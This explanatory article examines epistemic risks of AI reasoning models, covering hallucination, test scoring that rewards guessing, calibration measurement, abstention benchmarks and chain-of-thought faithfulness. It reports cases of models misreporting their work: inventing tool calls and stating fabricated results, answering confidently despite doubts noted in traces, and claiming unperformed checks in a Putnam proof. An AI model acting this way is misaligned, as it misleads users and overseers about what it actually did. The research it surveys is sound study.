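# Epistemic risks of AI reasoning models and how they might be governed

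## Reasoning models and how knowledge can be put at risk

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to produce a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which performed about as well as o1 at a lower cost. Some researchers worry that these models will damage what people and institutions know. Long, fluent reasoning can end in a wrong answer that looks right, or in a right answer that few people can check.

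### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers fit the function to an enormous body of writing. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. The number 8,051 is not prime, because it is 83 times 97. But a model with this training alone could easily answer the question "Is 8,051 a prime number?" with "Yes, 8,051 is prime", because the number is odd, does not end in 5 and looks like the numbers that appear in such sentences.

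Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model's text generation as a random walk over a graph of tokens, in which nothing distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They therefore regard hallucinations (plausible but false or invented statements that a model presents as fact) as an expected result of the method rather than a malfunction.

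In reinforcement learning, developers collect questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. The model produces many attempts at each question, a checker gives 1 to every attempt with the correct final answer and 0 to the rest, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek's method for R1, group relative policy optimisation, compares attempts at the same question. It scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the 8,051 question end in "not prime". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the text of the four correct attempts more likely and the text of the other twelve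 less likely. Over many questions, this favours attempts in which the model tries one approach, runs into trouble and tries another, since those reach correct answers more often.

A successful attempt might run like this. Division by 3, 7 and 11 fails. But 8,051 is 49 short of 8,100, which is 90 squared, and 49 is 7 squared, so the number equals 90 − 7 times 90 + 7, or 83 × 97. This intermediate text is the reasoning trace. Users often see only a summary of it, perhaps a line about looking for factors, followed by the answer. The reward, meanwhile, depends on the final answer alone. An attempt that simply guesses "not prime" earns the same 1 as an attempt that finds the factors, and nothing in the scheme guarantees that the steps in a trace are what produced the answer. (Developers can reward individual steps instead. They either pay people to label the steps, which is costly, or have a model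 continue from each step several times and check how often it reaches the correct answer.)

So the random-walk picture fits the first stage of training better than the second, which rewards correct answers and therefore has an objective tied to truth, at least where an answer key exists. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues' point about the reader still holds. A search engine returned a list of documents and left the user to judge them, while a language model returns one finished answer that the user can accept without evaluating it.

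The second stage has worked very well. Language models without it usually solved under 30% of the problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, while early reasoning models solved 50 to 80%. As of December 2026, the strongest models prove conjectures that had been open for decades. When they work as agents, taking many steps with software tools, they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, can split a task among 300 sub-agents. In November, Tillman (2026) reported in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving when they spend far more computation on a task than they ever spent on one in training. Models that work longer presumably also produce more text that nobody reads.

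### Why people believe what they have not checked

Anyone with a calculator and some patience can settle the question about 8,051 alone, but most beliefs can't be settled that way. *Testimony and Epistemic Risk* (Freedman, 2014) gives the example of one's own date and place of birth, which everybody takes on the word of others. It suggests that being told things, which philosophers call testimony, is arguably our most common source of belief.

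Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the classic account of how testimony can justify belief in expert matters. Suppose A has evidence for a proposition and B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, such as knowing that A has carried out a long, systematic inquiry. Hardwig argues that this makes B's belief rational, even if B could not conduct the inquiry or judge its quality, and might not understand it. Refusing to defer would leave B with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But B's reasons are unusual because they concern A rather than the proposition. Learning that A has the evidence does not strengthen the case for the proposition. A chain of people who believe something on each other's word therefore supports the belief only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

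Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who isolated and measured 47 events. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The researchers then split into five groups for the analysis, and one group spent some 60 person-years on about a third of the data. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig leaves readers to choose between two uncomfortable conclusions. Either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

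B can do little alone to guard against a bad expert. Hardwig thinks a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, whereas an expert's peers can test the arguments themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by the people who certify expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track record. Penalties also help. A surgeon can lose a licence and a physicist who invents data can lose a career, so both have reason to be careful even when the patient or the reader could never detect their faults.

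### Which of these supports a model has

Of the ways people judge human experts, track record carries over best to AI, because a developer can test a model on ten thousand questions with known answers, far more than a doctor could be expected to answer. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that users should treat an AI's output as one reason among others. Lange rejects, for AI, the stronger conclusion some philosophers draw from track records, that you should replace your own judgement with that of a source that reliably outperforms you because mixing in your own reasons only lowers your accuracy. On Lange's view, users should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence the system plausibly did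 not take into account.

It is hard to know which tasks a model can be trusted with beyond those it has been tested on. People rightly expect a mathematician who can factor 8,051 to manage other four-digit numbers. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) stress in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that generative AI fails less predictably. A system may do impressively on one task and fail on a similar one, and the user may not notice having moved from one to the other. The same test score therefore justifies trust in a model on a narrower range of tasks than it would for a person. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs that help people recognise a failing expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That is less true of reasoning models, whose traces can contain many false starts and corrections, but a user who sees only a tidy summary misses them.

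Peers check a reasoning model's output only when someone arranges it. A theorem submitted for publication goes to referees, but an answer in a chat window typically has one reader, who asked because they did not know. Consulting a second model may also help less than consulting a second doctor. Goldman observes that followers who slavishly repeat a guru's opinion add no credibility to it, and models trained on overlapping data may similarly share mistakes.

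Penalties for false claims hardly carry over from human testimony to language models. In ordinary testimony, a speaker takes responsibility for what they assert. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a language model inherits the written products of that practice without the standing of a speaker. A model that wrongly calls 8,051 prime faces no penalty. Its developer may lose customers, and a lawyer who files its output in court may lose a case, so any responsibility has to rest with the people around the model. *Experts or Authorities?* similarly attributes expertise to the "hybrid" agent formed when a human uses an AI system. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) partly disagree, because they think AI can itself be a source of epistemic authority, whether or not it counts as an expert. Neither position gives a user a reason to believe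 a particular answer.

### Epistemic risk

An epistemic risk is a threat to people's and institutions' ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way, and also includes threats to a healthy information environment. Philosophers also use the term more narrowly, for the risk of believing something false when accepting a claim as true. Yang and colleagues name persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops as the three main mechanisms, and think these probably amplify one another. They also think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

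Persuasion can do harm through deliberate manipulation or by accident, for instance when models flatter users and agree with them. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that systems may become far more persuasive than people while training still fails to make them reliably truthful. It is unclear how large the effect will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies in which tailoring messages to the individual raised persuasiveness by about 3 percentage points, and others that found small or null effects.

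Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, and the danger is that the user's own skill may fade. Most of the evidence used to come from surveys and interviews, which cannot show cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working on their own. Feedback loops arise when people and AI systems keep drawing on each other's output. Yang and colleagues argue that this is already making ideas more alike.

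Loops matter more once systems act without being asked. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can autonomously pursue epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the epistemic environment around it. The paper leaves open whether such a system has beliefs. A system that maintains a public table of primes, decides which entries to revise and publishes the changes fits this definition, while a chatbot that answers one question about 8,051 hardly does. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that, while compiling a report on market sentiment, picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse from social media and reports it as news, which other AI systems then repeat. Their proposed remedies include provenance records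 and protected "knowledge sanctuaries".

Such systems could degrade knowledge, leaving people with less of it or with worse grounds for it, or distort it, biasing it towards some conclusions. In the table of primes, for example, if a model mislabels as many primes as composites, each entry becomes less trustworthy, but a count of the primes may still be about right. If nearly all its mistakes are composites labelled prime, the count will be too high, and collecting more answers from the same model will not fix it.

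Whether a correct answer that nobody can check counts as degraded knowledge depends on a philosophical dispute. Reliabilists, whose view Marchal and colleagues draw on, hold that a process yields justified outputs as long as it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not anything in it has understanding. Freedman thinks justification requires reasons the believer can access. A well-tested track record could be such a reason, so the two views may differ less about a thoroughly tested model than about an untested one.

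### The argument in four premises

The argument that reasoning models endanger knowledge through their mistakes has four premises. Each is an empirical claim that could be false, and each might hold in medicine, for example, but not in mathematics.

1. *Models err with unwarranted confidence.* The property at issue is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. If models are well calibrated, or decline to answer when they should, the premise is false.
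2. *Users cannot check many of the outputs.* "8,051 is 83 times 97" takes one multiplication to verify. To rule on "8,051 is prime" by hand, a user may have to divide by as many as 24 primes, and a diagnosis or a long proof can be out of reach altogether. Cheap independent checks would defeat this premise.
3. *People rely on the outputs anyway.* Fluent and confident text invites deference, as Karnatak and colleagues note, but users might learn to discount it.
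4. *The errors then enter shared records.* A false answer in a private chat misleads one person. In a reference table, a journal or a court judgment it misleads everyone downstream, unless an editor, referee or judge stops it.

The rates in these premises multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of answers are confidently wrong, users cannot check 40% of those, they accept 80% of the ones they cannot check, and they copy 10% of what they accept into some record. Then 16 in every 10,000 answers put an error into a record. Cutting any one of the four rates to a tenth cuts the total to a tenth, but even that would add up to many errors over billions of answers. Cognitive offloading does harm even when the answers are right, since a student who asks a perfectly accurate model about every number never learns to look for factors.

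## Confident wrong answers and the effect of reasoning

The argument that reasoning models endanger knowledge starts from the claim that they give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. Asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that learning to predict text leaves a model prone to inventing rare facts, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward it for guessing. Three of the four authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the same ideas in plain language.

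### Facts that appear only once

Learning to predict text would lead a model to write false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai and colleagues show this by using a trained model as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off and rejects it otherwise. They prove that the share of false statements the model writes is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on a mixture of half true statements and half random but plausible falsehoods. So a model will write falsehoods wherever it cannot tell them from truths. The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is the ratio of valid to false answers, which is tiny for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures miscalibration, which training on text tends to keep small.

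Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can know one only if it appeared in the training data. Suppose the data mention 1,000 birthdays, 200 of them belonging to people whose birthday appears only once. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item is new. About 20% of further birthday questions would therefore concern people who are not in the data, and the model has no basis for answering those. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the model will then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. It will hardly ever get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the data.

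Adding admissions of ignorance to the training data does not solve this. If people in the data usually answer when asked for someone's birthday, a model that imitates them will usually answer too, even about people who do not appear in the data.

Other errors arise where a pattern exists but the model fits it badly. Language models read tokens instead of letters, so they are poorly suited to counting the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a bad fit also explains invented references, since most publications are mentioned many times. The claim that 8,051 is prime looks like an error of this kind. Long reasoning can fix it because the model can carry out the divisions in its trace, but reasoning can't correct a wrong birthday if the model never saw the date.

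Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat hallucination as the expected result of the method. Kalai and colleagues agree about the first stage of training, but think finished models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average. Guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance even when the chance of being right is only 1 in 365, as with a guess at someone's birthday.

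OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

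The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models often uses the same scoring. In the earlier example of 16 attempts at the question about 8,051, an attempt ending in "I don't know" would have scored −0.58, the same as one ending in "prime".

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors and telling the model the price. Pick a threshold t, the confidence below which the model should decline. A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and an error scores −t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is

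p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the model that is 30% sure now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points if it guesses. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer.

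The same penalty would change what reinforcement learning encourages. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, 8 are wrong and 4 decline, the average reward is −1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.79. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the attempts that decline score +0.70 and become more likely, while the wrong ones score −0.98.

Exams for people have long penalised errors, and so have some tests of AI. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise the model has no information about whether caution or a best guess will score better. They tried the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and a simple filter against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and declines if they disagree. The table shows the filter's effect when the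 questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Right, without → with filter | Wrong, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this filter for all four models, even though it removes between a third and two thirds of the false answers. When the questions stated the scoring, the filter improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the instructions told the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the filter, which is worse than if they had declined every question, so they were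 badly overconfident even after being told the penalty.

This is good evidence about incentives, but weaker evidence that scoring is the reason models still hallucinate. Developers can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released a model that scored two points lower on SimpleQA but made far fewer errors. Real users also rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty for wrong answers could still guess in ordinary use. Still, changing how a test is scored takes very little effort, and public bodies could require it.

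### Measuring calibration

Declining is all or nothing. A model can also answer and say how sure it is, and there are two common ways to check whether such statements are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy:

overconfidence = conf − acc.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks in more detail. Sort the N answers into bins by stated confidence, for instance 50–60%, 60–70% and so on. In each bin m, which holds n_m answers, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

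ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|.

For example, a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, then gives five with 65% confidence and gets four right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.225. Average confidence is 77.5% and accuracy is 70%, so overconfidence is only 0.075. The model was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and these errors partly cancel in the averages. The ECE counts every gap as positive, so it is never smaller than the overconfidence for the same answers.

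A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Evidence that reasoning makes models worse

If rewarding accuracy encourages guessing, models trained to reason with that reward should be less likely to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. Others leave out essential information, such as a question that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. The team also deleted information needed to solve ordinary mathematics and science problems. Another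 language model judged whether each response declined to answer, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and s1.1, which was built from Qwen 2.5 32B. They declined to answer 24% less often on average. They declined less often even on mathematics, where their accuracy on solvable problems had improved, and they often made up the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy further, but it declined no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

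Both of those models learned to reason by imitating traces, so they don't directly show the effect of reinforcement learning. To study that effect, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model learned first from example answers and then from preference data, which mark one answer as better than another. These stages mostly made it better at declining to answer, though not when a question lacked essential information. The reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded checkable answers, then made it worse at declining.

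The reasoning models also often wrote in their traces that a problem seemed to lack information, then gave a definite answer anyway. An instruction listing when to decline helped both kinds of model, so part of the problem seems to be habit.

The largest reported effect concerns invented tools. Tools are programs, such as a clock or a weather service, that an agent can call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools, each of which only that tool could fulfil, and then withheld the tool. Without a clock, the honest response to "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" is that the model can't check. A hallucinating model invents a clock function and reports the time it supposedly returned, which is arguably worse than an ordinary guess because it looks like evidence.

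Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on tasks that involve tools. One version had to write out its thinking before acting and the other acted directly, but the training was otherwise the same.

| Training | Invents a tool when it has none | Hallucinates when it has only an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
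| Acting directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Thinking, then acting | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The version that thought first also learned far more, as the last column shows, so some of its extra hallucination may come from learning tool use more thoroughly rather than from thinking itself. But hallucination also rose when the team trained the model only on school mathematics, without tools, which is harder to explain that way. Telling the model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the 90.2% hallucination rate only to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but also reduced the score on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The experiments cover single tool calls by open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

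*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which a model commits to an answer early and what it writes afterwards tends to agree with that answer. This would make the trace more consistent and the model more confident, whether or not the answer was right. To test this, Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and asked for no, light, medium or heavy reasoning. They report that expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with light reasoning, then fell to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning.

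These ECE figures can't be right as they stand, because ECE can't be smaller than overconfidence on the same answers, and the reported overconfidence for the same four conditions is 0.493, 0.249, 0.336 and 0.245. The overconfidence figures look more trustworthy, since with heavy reasoning the model reported about 98% confidence and was right 74% of the time, a gap close to the reported overconfidence. They suggest the opposite of the paper's headline finding, because the model was most overconfident when it did not reason at all. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other limits. Only 42% of responses were usable, and uncertain responses may have been the most likely to drop out. They varied the amount of reasoning only for this one small model, and only through instructions. The mechanism might still be real, but the experiment provides little evidence for it.

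### Evidence that reasoning helps

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The team built one of the sets, LifeEval, so that the correct level of confidence is known. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks at what age he will die and how likely that guess is to be within five years of the truth. Official life tables give the chance of surviving to each age and of dying at it. Multiplying the two for each age within five years of the guess and adding up the results gives the true probability that the guess is close enough. Varying the margin from 1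 to 20 years changes only the question's difficulty.

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models were better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The two groups' guesses were about equally likely to be right (54.2% and 52.8%), but the reasoning models reported 53.5% confidence on average and the chat models 66.5%. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence to difficulty better. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

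Some of the models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check for signs of this, and found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. With the suspect responses removed, the averages were 0.044 and 0.133. That leaves only 35 to 45 questions for each of those three models, so the best evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed almost no sign of having memorised the tables and still had an ECE of 0.037 on 692 questions. GPT-4o, the best chat model on the filtered questions, had an ECE of 0.084.

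The advantage is much smaller on some other question sets. The averages below come from the ECE that Michael and colleagues report for each model.

| Question set | Task | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer, often false | 0.15 | 0.20 |
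| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Reasoning models do best on questions that require working something out, which fits the distinction between birthdays and primes. But individual models vary a lot. Claude Sonnet 4, which counts as a reasoning model here, had the worst ECE of the 11 models on HaluEval, at 0.45.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. They found that reasoning step by step reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons, though this figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were. Each comparison used the same model with and without the steps, so differences between models can't explain the result. However, the prompt told the models to reason step by step, so the result shows that working through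 a medical question helps but not what reasoning training does to a model.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) seems to contradict this. Among 15 models given questions chosen to induce errors, those with explicit reasoning hallucinated in 68.7% of cases and those without it in 64.7%. The suggested reason is that a false premise early in the reasoning carries through to the end. But open models did worse than proprietary ones overall (72.5% against 62.6%), and four of the seven reasoning models were open, compared with two of the other eight. That difference alone would produce a gap of about 3 points, so the remaining effect of reasoning is close to zero.

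### Why the results differ

The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different kinds of questions. Michael and colleagues used questions that have answers, or at least a best guess with a known chance of being right, while AbstentionBench and *The Reasoning Trap* used questions that the model could not properly answer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs an answer key, so a model trained this way practices almost entirely on problems that can be solved. It might well learn to always find a solution, even if that means making up missing information such as the dog's weight.

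The tests also measure different things. Michael and colleagues ask for a probability, and reasoning models give fairly honest ones. AbstentionBench counts only doubt that a model volunteers in its final answer. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Reasoning models write doubts in their traces and then leave them out of their answers, which suggests that some models do. The second test is closer to what users experience, since they seldom ask for a probability.

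A model can also become less overconfident just by getting more questions right. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 99.7% confidence and was right 95% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B reported 90% and was right 38% of the time. R1 was less overconfident only because it solved more puzzles, and it might be just as overconfident as Llama on harder ones. This objection mostly doesn't apply to LifeEval, where both groups guessed about equally well, so LifeEval is the strongest evidence that reasoning models are better at judging how likely they are to be right.

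Finally, the worst results come from small or old models. When Qwen2.5-7B thought before acting, the rate at which it invented tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. In the newer Qwen3-32B, which lets users switch thinking on and off, switching it on raised the rate only from 5.1% to 8.8%. When an irrelevant tool was available, however, the rates were still high, at 46.6% with thinking off and 50.7% with it on. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models also differ in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini almost never declined, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the time. So rewarding only correct answers can make a reasoning model worse at admitting ignorance, but developers can evidently train one that admits it often.

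### Hallucination rates and false answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining a question neither raises nor lowers it. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The error rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that models had largely mastered, leaving harder ones.

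Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

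The example below uses 1,000 questions. Model A has roughly the figures of Claude Fable 5.2, and the other two are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, knows a lot | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Model B, knows less | 300 | 210 | 490 | 30% | 41% |
| Model C, knows little and is cautious | 50 | 76 | 874 | 8% | 60% |

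Model A has nearly twice the hallucination rate of model B but gives far fewer false answers, because it has far fewer gaps in its knowledge. Model C gives the fewest false answers, mainly because it rarely answers at all, and any answer it does give is probably wrong.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't know. The number of false answers measures how much error it produces over a given number of questions. The last column indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives, and corresponds to the hypothetical 5% in the previous section's calculation. By that measure, greater knowledge has made models much more reliable. But when the leading model doesn't know the answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

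### Training a model to report its confidence

A penalty with a fixed threshold teaches a model when not to answer. A developer can also train the model to state how confident it is so that readers can set their own threshold, though they may ignore the stated confidence. This training requires a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe.

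The Brier score is the usual example. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The penalty is (q − y)². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. A developer can subtract this penalty from the ordinary reward, so that an attempt earns

y − (q − y)².

A model that is 30% sure and reports 30% then scores 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average. If it reports 90% instead, it averages 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27. In general, an honest report of confidence p scores p² on average. This rises with p, so the model still scores higher by looking for the answer most likely to be right.

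The logarithmic scoring rule, though proper, can favor answers the model knows are false. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If q is the model's stated confidence, the rule adds ln q to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. A model that is 30% sure and says so can expect about −0.31. It would earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is false and reporting zero confidence.

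Michael and colleagues note that training on people's ratings can instead teach a model to sound sure if raters prefer assured answers. Rewards based on the Brier score avoid this, but they need questions with known answers. On other questions, the model has to rely on whatever signs of a correct answer it learned in training.

An answer is more likely to be right if a model reaches it consistently across repeated attempts, so confidence that tracks consistency will look well calibrated on most tests. Research from September 2026 found that trained confidence does partly track consistency instead of truth. Such confidence is misleading when a model consistently makes the same error. If a model calls 8,051 prime in 15 out of 16 attempts, confidence based on consistency would be about 94%, even though 8,051 is not prime.

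Confident wrong answers are common. Kalai and colleagues tested a filter that lets a wrong answer through only if the model judges that its two attempts agree. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got through, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

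## Whether written reasoning shows why a model answered

A reader who doubts a confident answer can look at the steps the model wrote before giving it. The steps are sound if they make a good argument for the answer, and faithful if they reflect what actually produced it. People often confuse the two, but reasoning can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime and is shown a note claiming that "not prime" is the answer in the answer key. The model might take its answer from the note and then write out 83 × 97 = 8,051. The argument is sound, but the model's answer came from the note, and a similar note could have led it to call 8,053 composite, although that number is prime. Now suppose there is no note, and the model writes that the digits of 8,051 add up to 14, that 14 is divisible by 7, and that 8,051 therefore is too. Adding up digits works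 as a test for divisibility by 3 and 9 but not by 7. If the model answered "not prime" because of this step, the trace is faithful but the argument is invalid, even though the answer is correct.

Right answers with bad steps do occur. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it had tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed a "careful examination" that appears nowhere in its steps. A proof has to rule out every set. (When n is 3 or more, for example, a, b and c must all be even, so halving them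 gives a smaller solution, and whole numbers can't be halved forever.)

A reader can judge a proof by whether its steps are sound, without knowing how the model found it. If a model factors 8051 into 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying, and programs can check much longer proofs if they are written in a formal language. A medical or policy judgement is harder to assess this way because its steps rarely prove the conclusion. A model could write a reasonable case for either of two blood-pressure drugs. If it chose one because of an advertisement among the pages it had read, every sentence in the trace could be true and the reader would still misjudge how far to trust the recommendation. Faithfulness also matters for predicting what a model will do next, since a model that copies answer keys will be wrong whenever the key is wrong.

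A correct answer is weak evidence that the written reasoning behind it is faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps each step in a trace logically needs. They then use the model's own probabilities to measure how much information each step draws from the steps it needs (D₂) and how much more it draws from the rest of the earlier text (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). For example, if the step concluding that a number is "not prime" drew as much on an abandoned division by 7 as on the number's factors, half of that step's dependence would be unfaithful. On mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, this share was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answers were right. The measure takes the question as given, so it would miss the influence of a note in the question itself.

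### Planting a hint

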